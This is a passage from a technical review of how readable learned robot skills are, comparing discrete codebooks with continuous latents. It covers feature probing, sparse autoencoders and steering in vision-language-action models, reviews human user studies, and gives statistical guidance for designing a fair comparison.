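DUSDi's experiments use discrete skill components with five values each, although people sometimes cite it for continuous skills. The paper's appendix explains how to make the components continuous without changing the objective, but gives no results. The experiments do show that discreteness contributes little to disentanglement. Hu and colleagues compared DUSDi with a method that has the same discrete components but maximises only the information between the whole skill and the whole state. In a simulated home, where a wheeled robot with an arm points a remote control at appliances,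 DUSDi scored 0.833 for disentanglement and the other method scored 0.017. A score of 1 would mean that each component affects only one factor.

The other method's complete skills also predicted the state, scoring 0.752 on this measure against 0.854 for DUSDi. But a person would have to know all three components to predict anything, which means learning up to $5^3 = 125$ combinations. If the components were perfectly separate, learning 15 values would be enough.

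DUSDi also keeps part of each skill's meaning stable across training runs. The reward ties component 2, for example, to the same factor every time, though setting that component to 4 may do something different after retraining. This requires giving DUSDi a list of factors. Hu and colleagues also got the method to work from images in a simpler simulation, after training a separate network to find the objects.

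### Reading a network after training

If a company already has a trained robot with continuous latents and can't add labels or change the reward, the simplest option is to cluster the latents and look at what the robot does in each cluster. Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, did this for groups of simulated agents. They trained a model with one continuous latent for each agent's behaviour and another for the whole group's. In a small test world, three agents could each climb any of three hills, and each agent's latents formed three prominent clusters. The clusters they examined matched particular hills. They also report that clusters from recordings of a hide-and-seek game closely matched labels from human experts.

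Some of that clustering comes from the prior for the group latent, a mixture of Gaussians. The researchers chose it because it produces visible clusters, much as a commitment loss does. The match with the expert labels is more convincing, since the prior can't make the clusters agree with a person's categories. However, these behaviours are whole strategies, which are probably easier to tell apart than ten steps of an arm's movement.

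A linear probe tests whether a network's internal vector $h$ encodes a chosen property, such as the height of the gripper. It learns weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ predicts that property. If the prediction works on new recordings, the network contains the information in an accessible form, but it may not use it. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained probes on five vision-language-action models and could identify the type of prompt, such as a negated command, with over 99% accuracy from the late layers. Yet when they told the model $\pi_{0.5}$ not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. An engineer who saw from the probe that the network had encoded the negation might have expected the arm to stay still.

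Probes also find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It rebuilds an internal vector $x$ from a small selection out of thousands of learned directions:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g} z_g\, d_g, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } z_g \text{ different from zero}$$

Each direction $d_g$ is a feature, and $z_g$ is its strength. The features are somewhat like a codebook for a network built without one, except that several entries can be active at once and each has a strength. People then name the features from the situations in which they are active. There are thousands of features, so naming them all by hand would take a lot of work. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), people audit only a sample by hand, and a classifier trained on their verdicts sorts the rest.

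Ordinary SAEs handle continuous quantities badly. If the network represents the gripper's position as a curve through its internal space, no single direction fits the curve, so the SAE covers it with several features, each active on one stretch. A person then has to discover that these features all represent the gripper's position. The same problem occurs with codes on a circle, but here it arises inside a continuous model.

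*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces each direction with a block of directions, typically three. A block is active or inactive as a whole. The length of its activation shows how strongly the feature is present, and the position within the block shows which variant it is. One block in $\pi_{0.5}$ varies with the position of the robot's hand in space, even though the model receives joint angles, not hand coordinates. The axes within a block are still as arbitrary as a plain VAE's, so a person can name the block "hand position" but has to plot it against real coordinates to read a value from it.

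### Steering a robot with the features

As with codes, we can test a feature's name by setting the feature and checking whether the robot behaves as the name predicts. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran an early test of this kind without an SAE. They compared the internal activity of two models with the vectors the models use for words, and found directions in that activity associated with concepts such as speed and direction of movement. Changing the activity along these directions altered the behaviour of a simulated robot and a real UR5 arm without retraining.

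In the study of block features, the researchers told a robot to pick up one object and put it in a basket, then edited a few features on the noun in the instruction so that the robot would choose a different object. They used three pairs of objects, such as an apple and a banana, and ran 60 trials with each kind of feature.

| Features edited | Average number | Went for the new object | Grasped it | Finished the task |
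|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE features | 2.5 | 88.3% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Three-dimensional blocks | 2.3 | 100% | 96.7% | 93.3% |

Both the blocks and the SAE features gave good results, in a network that represents its instructions with continuous vectors. The objects and the basket were in new positions in every trial, so the edit can't have meant "reach to the left". This makes the test stricter than the fixed-code test of LISA's code 14. The comparison slightly favors the blocks, because 2.3 blocks contain about seven adjustable numbers and 2.5 SAE features contain only two or three.

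SAE features did better than blocks when the researchers edited the image representation at a middle layer. They reproduced 97.3% of the intended effect in new scenes, compared with 84.6% for blocks, although the edit took 36 SAE features on average and only 20 blocks. When the researchers edited the predicted target position near the end of the network, one SAE feature or one block was enough. Both tests looked only at the first predicted movement. The researchers did not try these edits on complete tasks, where the edit would have to follow objects as the camera and arm moved.

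Another feature, a block in $\pi_{0.5}$, comes closer to a skill because it is active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers used it to find the moments of recovery in a large set of demonstrations, then fine-tuned a model with no training signal from those moments, about 1.4% of the total. To test this model, they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. The time rose from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds in the paper's table, and from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds in its text. Removing random moments raised it only to 4.3 seconds in the table. The filtered model still completed all 20 ordinary trials. Despite the conflicting figures, this is good evidence that the feature's name fits, because the researchers could predict from it which ability the robot would lose.

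Steering can also work when the name given to a latent is wrong. Grant and colleagues recorded the activity in two late layers of $\pi_{0.5}$ while a real UR10e arm put a soft toy in a bowl, then wrote that activity into the network when the robot had been told to stack blocks. The arm went for the toy in 18 of 26 runs, and in none of 25 runs without the intervention. In the opposite direction, the arm followed the replayed block-stacking activity in all 26 runs. The natural names for these patterns are "toy in bowl" and "stack blocks". But when the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, so the activity represented a place and not an object. The noun edits followed objects to new positions, so how well a name holds when objects move may depend on which part of the network the latent comes from.

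### Features that don't add up to the whole

A codebook model passes on only the code, so a complete list of codes covers everything the skill latent can convey. A list of SAE features may leave out information that the network uses. Grant and colleagues trained an SAE on $\pi_{0.5}$'s internal vectors, averaged over 50 action steps. Its reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variance, but when they put it back into the network, the robot's success rate dropped from 89.9% to 3.3%. The missing few per cent included the information that distinguishes approaching an object, handling it and finishing. An SAE that treated each step separately reached 81% success in a related test.

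They also switched off single features that they had linked to concepts. This had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same concept and each named feature is only part of the mechanism. In some layers, however, removing one feature often ruined the task. That is also weak evidence for the feature's name, since a robot can fail for many reasons unrelated to the named concept. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) likewise reduced two models' success by suppressing features that coincide with events in the task. Making a robot do something specific, as the noun edits did, is stronger evidence because it is less likely to happen by accident.

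### Numbered skills in a continuous space

Some systems combine discrete and continuous skills. *A Central Motor System Inspired Pre-training Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (Zhang, Hua and Ding, 2023) starts with ten numbered skills and turns each into a small cloud of points in a seven-dimensional space. The high-level controller can later choose any point in that space. During practice, the reward for moving forward has a weight of $z/9$ for skill $z$, rising from zero for skill 0 to one for skill 9. Unlike ordinary codebook indices, the numbers therefore have an order that should stay the same after retraining. That order doesn't necessarily extend to the space between the clouds, because another training term pushes all ten apart regardless of their numbers.

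By contrast, *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (Zhu, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports results from continuous latents. Its method, LOKI, used 71 demonstrations from Franka Kitchen, covering three tasks of four steps each. One task was to open the microwave, move the kettle, turn on the light and open a hinged cabinet. The only supervision was a task label for each demonstration.

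LOKI makes a first segmentation with a VQ-VAE. The task label restricts which codebook vectors the VQ-VAE may use, so movements that belong to only one task end up close to one vector, while movements that several tasks share lie between vectors. LOKI converts the distances to probabilities and computes their entropy. With three vectors, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give 0.16 bits, and equal probabilities give 1.58 bits. LOKI places a border where the entropy changes suddenly. The resulting code reflects the choice of tasks more than the movement. For example, the kettle counts as task-specific only because the other two tasks don't include it.

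A continuous VAE then refines the segments. LOKI adds a border wherever the VAE's reconstruction error suddenly rises, groups the resulting segments with k-means, and removes any border between neighbours in the same group. Finally, k-means assigns numbers to the shared skills, and each task-specific skill gets its own number. The procedure forces all demonstrations of a task to have the same sequence of skills, so their agreement is not an empirical result.

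Zhu and colleagues plot the VAE's latents and colour each segment by its true step. Segments of the same step scatter widely, but the cluster centres are distinct. The clusters for the microwave and the hinged cabinet lie near each other, which they attribute to the arm's similar turning movement in both steps. This is reasonable evidence that a continuous space can have regions that people can name, but it would be stronger with a less regular dataset. Every demonstration starts with the microwave and ends with the hinged cabinet, and the VAE also encodes the state of the kitchen, so the clusters may partly reflect how far the task has progressed.

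The group also trained two versions of the low-level policy, one that receives the skill number and one that receives the continuous embedding. They measured how well each predicts the next step in demonstrations held back from training.

| Method | What the policy receives | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| LOKI | Skill number | 6.94 |
| LOKI | Continuous embedding | 7.76 |
| OPAL | Continuous latent | 10.6 |
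| Plain imitation | Task label, no skills | 2.09 |

According to the paper's text, the embeddings did better because they capture variations within a skill, but the table shows lower errors for the skill numbers, both on average and in all three tasks. Either the text or the table must be wrong, and the paper gives no way to tell which. The difference is small compared with the spread of the errors, which had standard deviations of 15.3 and 9.69. Plain imitation, which has no skills to interpret, predicted the demonstrations far better than either version. According to the abstract, LOKI also achieved high success rates and solved a new task by recombining its skills, but neither result appears in the experiments.

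## What a convincing test would need to show

Zhu and colleagues' error figures for LOKI show how well a network can use a skill number. Readability depends on how well people can use it, and they might do much better or worse than the network. In most of the skill papers, only the researchers who trained the model interpreted the latents. Studies in neighbouring fields have shown latents and explanations to other people. Their tasks would mostly work for robot skills, though some of their problems would also apply.

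### Rebuilding a target with sliders

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave people an image and one control for each dimension of a model's latent representation. Participants had to move the controls until the decoder's output matched a target image, and could skip a puzzle only after working on it for a while. Someone who knows what each control does should solve more puzzles.

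To check that the task measures understanding, the group used three models whose readability they already knew. One had a control for each known property of the data, such as the size and position of a shape. A plain autoencoder mixed these properties together, and a VAE fell between the two. For each of two datasets, 15 people recruited online tried all three models. The table shows the share of puzzles they solved.

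| Model | Simple shapes | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| One control per known property | 75% | 83% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% |
| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 34% |

Ross and colleagues also tried a simpler quiz, which failed. Participants saw examples of low, medium and high values of one dimension, then had to say which value a new example had. On the curves, they got 81% right with the plain autoencoder and only 65% with the readable model. People who thought aloud said they matched pictures by eye without working out what the dimension meant. Some questions about the readable model were also unfairly hard, because a shape rotated by almost a full turn looks the same as one that has hardly turned. A quiz on robot skills could fail in the same way if participants can match a clip to an example with the same starting scene.

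A further experiment, on handwritten digits, comes closest to comparing discrete and continuous latents. Two of the models had a discrete control for the digit and sliders for its style. People solved 73% of the puzzles with the one that learned the digits from labels, and 51% with the other, InfoGAN, which learned them imperfectly without labels. They solved 62% with a VAE variant that had only continuous dimensions and no labels. So the discrete control seems to have helped only when labels fixed its meaning. But with 15 people per model, the gap between 51% and 62% is only about one standard error. Some participants also never touched the buttons for the discrete control, which the practice round hadn't included.

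In a smaller study, participants could write a name next to each control. Four of the five people who used the labelled model with five sliders named its discrete control, and all four names referred to the digit. No control of the plain autoencoder with five sliders got more than one name. Such agreement is good evidence that a name reflects the latent rather than the expectations of whoever trained the model.

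It would be risky to copy the digit study's exclusion of anyone who solved none of the seven puzzles. Because of this rule, Ross and colleagues needed 156 participants to get 105. They kept only 42% of the people who tried the hardest model, compared with 88% for the model that lost the smallest share. The hardest model's average therefore comes only from people who solved at least one puzzle, which makes the model look more readable than it was.

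The task would transfer easily to skills. A participant would watch a short clip of the robot and look for a latent that reproduces it from the same starting position. But with 16 codes, a participant can try them all. With sliders, they can adjust one at a time while watching the match score, as many of Ross and colleagues' participants did when they didn't understand a model. The participant's first choice is therefore better evidence of understanding than whether they eventually find a match.

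### Steering an arm through a continuous latent

In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021) had people control a robot through its latents. A person with a disability might have to steer a seven-joint arm with a joystick that moves along only two axes. The usual solution is to switch between modes, such as one for moving the hand and another for turning it. Losey and colleagues instead trained a VAE with a two-dimensional latent and used the joystick position as the latent.

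In the first study, ten people used the robot to place a fork above a marshmallow of their choice and succeeded in 44 of 50 trials. They were also faster than people in an earlier study who had used mode switching with strong automatic assistance. In the second study, 11 people made a simplified apple pie by pouring and stirring ingredients. They finished sooner with the learned latent than with direct control of the hand, although the VAE was trained on less than seven minutes of demonstrations. However, they did not rate the learned controller as significantly more consistent and had no clear preference for it.

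Ten more people cut tofu and made a marshmallow dessert, and they did best when the latent was combined with automatic assistance. Two disabled men who had used robot arms for years then tried this combination over a video link. Both took more than five minutes to make the dessert with direct control and less than two with the latent. One was unsure at first what the joystick directions meant, but said that "after using it for a minute or two it was really, really intuitive".

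People can learn to control a continuous latent quickly, even one that nobody has named. Losey and colleagues write that their latent actions don't always have a meaning such as "stabbing" or "cutting". They deliberately let the effect of a joystick direction depend on the situation, so the same push can move the fork towards the tofu from a distance and cut the tofu once the fork is there. A person watching the arm can correct it at once, but someone who chooses a ten-step skill and then has to wait would find the same change of meaning much harder to cope with.

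The final study also had ten participants, who watched a few sample movements and marked which joystick direction they would expect to produce each one. The program then learned a mapping from the joystick to the latent for each person. When the learning included extra assumptions, such as that opposite directions should undo each other, people worked faster and reversed their own movements less often. A latent can therefore be hard to use simply because its directions don't match what people expect, and a few labels may fix that without retraining the robot. None of the user studies tested discrete codes, so they can't show whether discrete or continuous latents are easier to control.

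### Predicting what an agent will do

In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested whether people could predict how a simulated car would drive. The car compares its current situation with stored examples called prototypes, one for each type of action, and the similarities determine what it does. Each prototype is a real moment from the car's recordings, so it resembles a codebook entry that a person can look at. Twenty-five people saw the prototypes, and another 25 got no explanation. Both groups looked at 20 driving situations and rated on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely.

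The two groups gave similar ratings in the ten ordinary situations, where the car drove safely. The car failed in the other ten, which had new road types and red obstacles. There, people who had seen the prototypes rated the car's safety more accurately, while the others tended to overestimate it. This is encouraging, but the car was safe in every ordinary scene and failed in every unusual one, so the prototypes may have helped people only by showing them what an ordinary track looks like. To rule this out, a study would need some unusual scenes that the car handles well and some ordinary ones in which it fails.

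The method builds on PW-Net, which normally relies on prototypes chosen by people. Kenny, Tucker and Shah introduced PW-Net in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (2023). In their user study, too, prototypes led to better task performance and better-calibrated trust than standard explanations or no explanation. When Vamshi and Yang had people rate how well each prototype represented its action, the hand-picked ones scored slightly higher for every action except accelerating.

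Later work used a real car. Kenny (2024), with researchers at MIT and the autonomous-vehicle company Motional, built CW-Net, which inserts named concepts such as "close to cyclist" into the middle of a car's planning network. The final part of the network has to use these concepts to choose a path. The concepts get their meaning from labels on 130 million driving scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026). The explanations helped a safety driver on a private track and improved predictions in a study with 99 participants, according to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. This is good evidence that internal concepts can be readable, but only for concepts that people defined in advance.

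One case from the track shows how a prediction test can mislead. The car always stopped as it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that it had detected the cyclist. The concepts showed that it had not. The network had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency brake had stopped the car. If asked only whether the car would stop, the driver would have been right every time while being wrong about why.

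The name given to a skill code can mislead people. If a code called "close drawer" actually makes the arm push forwards, people who go by the name will still predict the robot's behaviour correctly as long as an open drawer is in front of the arm. A useful test would also start the robot in front of a mug, where the code would push the mug even though there is no drawer to close.

### A test for each property

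To test consistency, researchers can start the robot from many new positions, keep the latent the same and record what happens. Losey and colleagues give a formal version. If the robot starts in states $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the same latent takes it to $s_1'$ and $s_2'$, then

$$d_M(s_1', s_2') < \epsilon \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|s_1 - s_2\| < \delta$$

where $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are positive numbers and $d_M$ measures a difference that matters for the task, such as the angle of the hand when pouring. But this condition covers only neighbouring starting states. A kitchen code that opens the microwave at one end of the counter and switches on the stove at the other could pass, so the starting positions need to cover the whole workspace. A simple score is then the chance that two randomly chosen runs under code $k$ have the same outcome:

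$$A_k = \sum_b p(b \mid k)^2$$

Here $p(b \mid k)$ is the share of runs with code $k$ that end in outcome $b$, one of a list of outcomes that the researchers write beforehand. A code that closes the drawer in 90% of runs and does nothing in the rest scores 0.82. The kitchen code scores 0.5 if half the runs start at each end. Scoring runs with randomly chosen codes in the same way provides a baseline, much like the random patches that Eaton and colleagues used.

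An odd-one-out test is a good way to measure distinctness. Chang and colleagues introduced one, called word intrusion, in 2009 for topic models, which are programs that sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. People see several leading words from one theme and one word that doesn't belong, and try to spot the intruder. For skills, a participant could watch four clips, three produced by one code and the fourth by another, and try to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. All four clips need different starting positions, since otherwise people could pick out the one with the unusual background.

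*ProtoryNet* (2020) used a related task to test a program that classifies text by comparing it with example sentences. For each sentence, 111 people chose the best match from the example the program had picked, two random examples and "none of the above". They agreed with this program more often than with an older one, and people without a technical background did about as well as the rest, so a robot study could probably recruit ordinary users for such a task.

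An odd-one-out test would also expose duplicate codes. LADS has three codes that all move the arm towards the drawer, and people would probably do little better than guess when telling them apart. Researchers should decide beforehand whether to merge such codes, since duplicates are harmless for many purposes. Testing every code is equally important, because showing only the best few would hide the poor ones. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 users found only 27% of one model's learned prototypes, and 20% of another's, fully useful for identifying the class.

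To test control, a researcher sets the code by hand and counts how often the robot does what the code's name describes, then compares this with how often it does the same thing from the same positions under other codes. Garg and colleagues did part of this for LISA's code 14. A full test would include every code and weight each by how much the robot uses it. If ten of 16 codes pass but the robot spends 60% of its time in the other six, the names that passed cover only 40% of its behaviour. With continuous skills, the researcher would test several points in each named region, because behaviour at the edge may differ from behaviour at the centre.

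Testing stability requires at least two training runs with different seeds. Both encoders label the same held-out recordings, and the researcher pairs the codes from the two runs one to one so that the labels agree on as many segments as possible. The percentage of agreement can be misleading because labels can often match by chance. If each run independently and randomly gives 90% of segments one code and 10% another, the labels still agree on 82% of segments on average.

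The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by looking at pairs of segments. Let $A$ be the number of pairs that share a code in the first run, $B$ the number that share a code in the second, and $S$ the number that share a code in both. With $n$ segments,

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A + B) - E}, \qquad E = \frac{A\,B}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $E$ is the value of $S$ to expect by chance. The index is 1 if both runs form the same groups, whatever their numbering, and about 0 on average if the groups are unrelated.

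If the robot that reaches evenly in all directions has four codes per run, and the borders in one run are shifted by 45 degrees from those in the other, 80 reaches form four groups of 20 in each run. Each group shares ten reaches with each of two groups in the other run. $A$ and $B$ are both 760, $S$ is 360 and $E$ is about 183. The index is 0.31, although half of the labels agree after matching.

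Biologists have a similar problem with programs such as MoSeq, which divide recordings of an animal into short recurring movements called syllables. They can fit the model several times to the same recordings and check which syllables coincide across fits. A syllable that appears in nearly every fit is a better candidate for a real unit of behaviour than one that appears in only one.

With robots, researchers can also run the codes. After matching the codes on one set of recordings, they can give each code in the second training run the name of its match in the first, then repeat the control test. If the code named "open drawer" still makes the robot open the drawer, its meaning has survived retraining. For continuous skills, researchers could cluster both spaces and compare the groups. They could first rotate one space to fit the other, since the choice of axes is arbitrary.

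A test of predictability needs participants who had no part in training the model. Some would see the robot's starting position, the active code, and whatever guide to the codes a real user would have, then choose what happens next from several options. Others would make the same choice after seeing only the starting position. The difference in accuracy between the two groups would show how much the code helps. This comparison matters because in some scenes, such as one with a single open drawer and nothing else within reach, people may predict the outcome almost perfectly without any code.

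### A fair comparison

A fair study would train three kinds of skill on the same recordings with the same decoder: codebook skills, continuous skills, and continuous skills clustered after training. It would train each kind with and without the same language-alignment loss, making six designs. Each design would need several seeds, for the reasons given below.

The clustered version matters because a finite list is useful in itself. Researchers could divide the continuous latents into 16 regions with k-means and give participants a name for each region, while the robot continues to act on the exact latent. If this version worked as well as the codebook, people could get the benefit of a list without the robot having to learn with one.

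| Comparison | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|
| Codebook and continuous skills | The codebook changes how well people understand the skills |
| Codebook and clustered continuous skills | Quantising during training has an effect beyond providing a list |
| With and without alignment, same kind of skill | Language training changes how well people understand the skills |
| Real codes and shuffled codes | People get useful information from the codes |
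| Code plus starting state and starting state only | The code adds to what the scene already reveals |

In the shuffled control, participants see a code from a different, randomly chosen episode, and everything else stays the same. They may do worse than people who see no code at all, because the wrong code can lead them to abandon a good guess. The no-code control shows how well people can guess from the scene alone, while the shuffled control shows how much they rely on the codes.

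Information capacity is hard to match exactly. With 16 codes, a researcher could adjust the KL weight until the VAE's average penalty matches the codebook's limit of 4 bits, or 2.77 nats, but either model may carry less information than that. It would be safer to train each design at several capacities and compare the results, especially since Bu and colleagues found that the strength of the limit mattered more than its type.

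The high-level policies also need to be comparable. In Jiang and colleagues' ablation, changing how the policy chose a code reduced success as much as removing the codebook did. A continuous policy should therefore be able to represent several separate options instead of outputting a point between them. In tests of consistency and control, researchers can avoid this problem by setting the latents themselves.

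One group of people should name the skills before the test, and a different group should use those names. The first group could watch clips of each code and describe it in a few words, and the second could then try to match the descriptions to new clips. This matching would reveal vague names such as "moves the arm", which fits every clip equally well and so doesn't help anyone choose. Participants also need the same study time and the same number of example clips for discrete and continuous skills, along with sliders or a map for the continuous ones.

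The recordings will also affect the outcome, so a study should include both clearly separate behaviours, which suit codebooks, and smoothly varying ones, which suit continuous skills. Participants should predict how far or how hard the robot will push, as well as which object will move.

### How many trials it would take

Suppose people with a codebook predict the robot's behaviour correctly 60% of the time, and people with continuous skills do so 50% of the time. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of trials needed per group is roughly

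$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.49}{0.01} \approx 384$$

where $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.5$, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 trials per group is a reasonable target. A difference of this size is realistic. In *This Looks Like Those* (2023), users of one way of explaining an image classifier reached 62.1% accuracy, while users of an older one reached 51.5%, which was not significantly better than guessing.

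The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but one person's answers tend to be alike, since some people are more careful than others. If each person answers $m$ questions and the correlation between two answers from the same person is $\rho$, the required number of trials grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

With 20 questions per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The study would then need about 760 trials, or 38 people, per group. Under the same assumptions, Vamshi and Yang's 500 ratings per group would count as about 256 independent ratings.

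Seeds cause a more serious problem, because adding people doesn't solve it. Suppose some codebooks are more readable than others, so that average accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, and continuous models vary just as much. With three seeds per design, the standard error of the difference is at least $5\sqrt{2/3} \approx 4.1$ points, even with a million participants. A ten-point difference is then about 2.4 standard errors, which isn't enough for significance with so few seeds. With ten seeds per design, the standard error could fall to 2.2 points. Many skill papers use three to five seeds to measure success rates, which would be too few here unless readability varies less than this.

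Six designs and five properties also give researchers many opportunities to find a difference by chance. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they lowered their significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0001. A robot study could avoid such a strict threshold by choosing one main comparison in advance. The best one is probably how much the code improves prediction, averaged over all the skills the robot uses.

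### Which results would favour which side

The case for discrete skills would be strong if people predicted the robot's behavior better with codebook skills than with either plain or clustered continuous skills, and the advantage held across seeds. If the codebook beat only the plain version, engineers could keep continuous skills and add a list of names afterwards. If alignment improved predictions for both kinds of skill much more than the codebook did, as it did for task success in LADS with camera images, the choice between discrete and continuous skills would matter less than alignment.

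The test would favour continuous skills if people could name their regions as reliably as they name the discrete codes, and could also better predict amounts, such as how far a drawer will open. A tie is hard to establish because a small study that finds no significant difference may have missed one. To show with 80% power that two designs with 60% accuracy differ by less than 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 1,640 independent trials per group, roughly four times as many as in the example above.

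A codebook could also be better than continuous skills on some properties and worse on others. For example, its codes might be easy to tell apart and control in every training run, but divide up behaviour differently each time. Whether that matters depends on what people want to use the codes for.

An engineer debugging one trained robot can cope with unstable codes, because the list of names has to hold only for that robot. Consistency and control matter more, and an occasional wrong name wastes only some time. A suitable test is whether engineers who see the latents find the cause of a failure faster, or more often, than engineers who see only video. Arora and colleagues traced CoBoVLA's failures through its codes, but they had built the system themselves. A test with outsiders could include planted faults, so that the cause is known.

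If a person steers the robot, a study could measure how long the task takes and how much of that time the person spends undoing movements, as Losey and colleagues did. It could also record how much practice people need. Names for the controls may hardly matter if the person can learn what they do by trying them. A fair test would compare a menu of codes with a joystick both on tasks that involve choosing an object and on tasks that involve adjusting a movement, because each interface probably suits one kind of task better.

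Safety assurance is much more demanding, because a code can be accurate on average and still fail in rare cases. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a code named "hold still" moves the arm in fewer than one in 1,000 uses. Even if the arm never moves during testing, this takes about 3,000 independent trials, since $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$. Testing every code in a 16-code codebook this way would take about 48,000 trials. The starting positions would also have to resemble those the robot will meet in use. Engineers would have to repeat the tests after retraining unless they had shown that the codes are stable. The tests would also need to cover anything that can move the arm without going through the code, such as the continuous correction that STAR adds to its actions.
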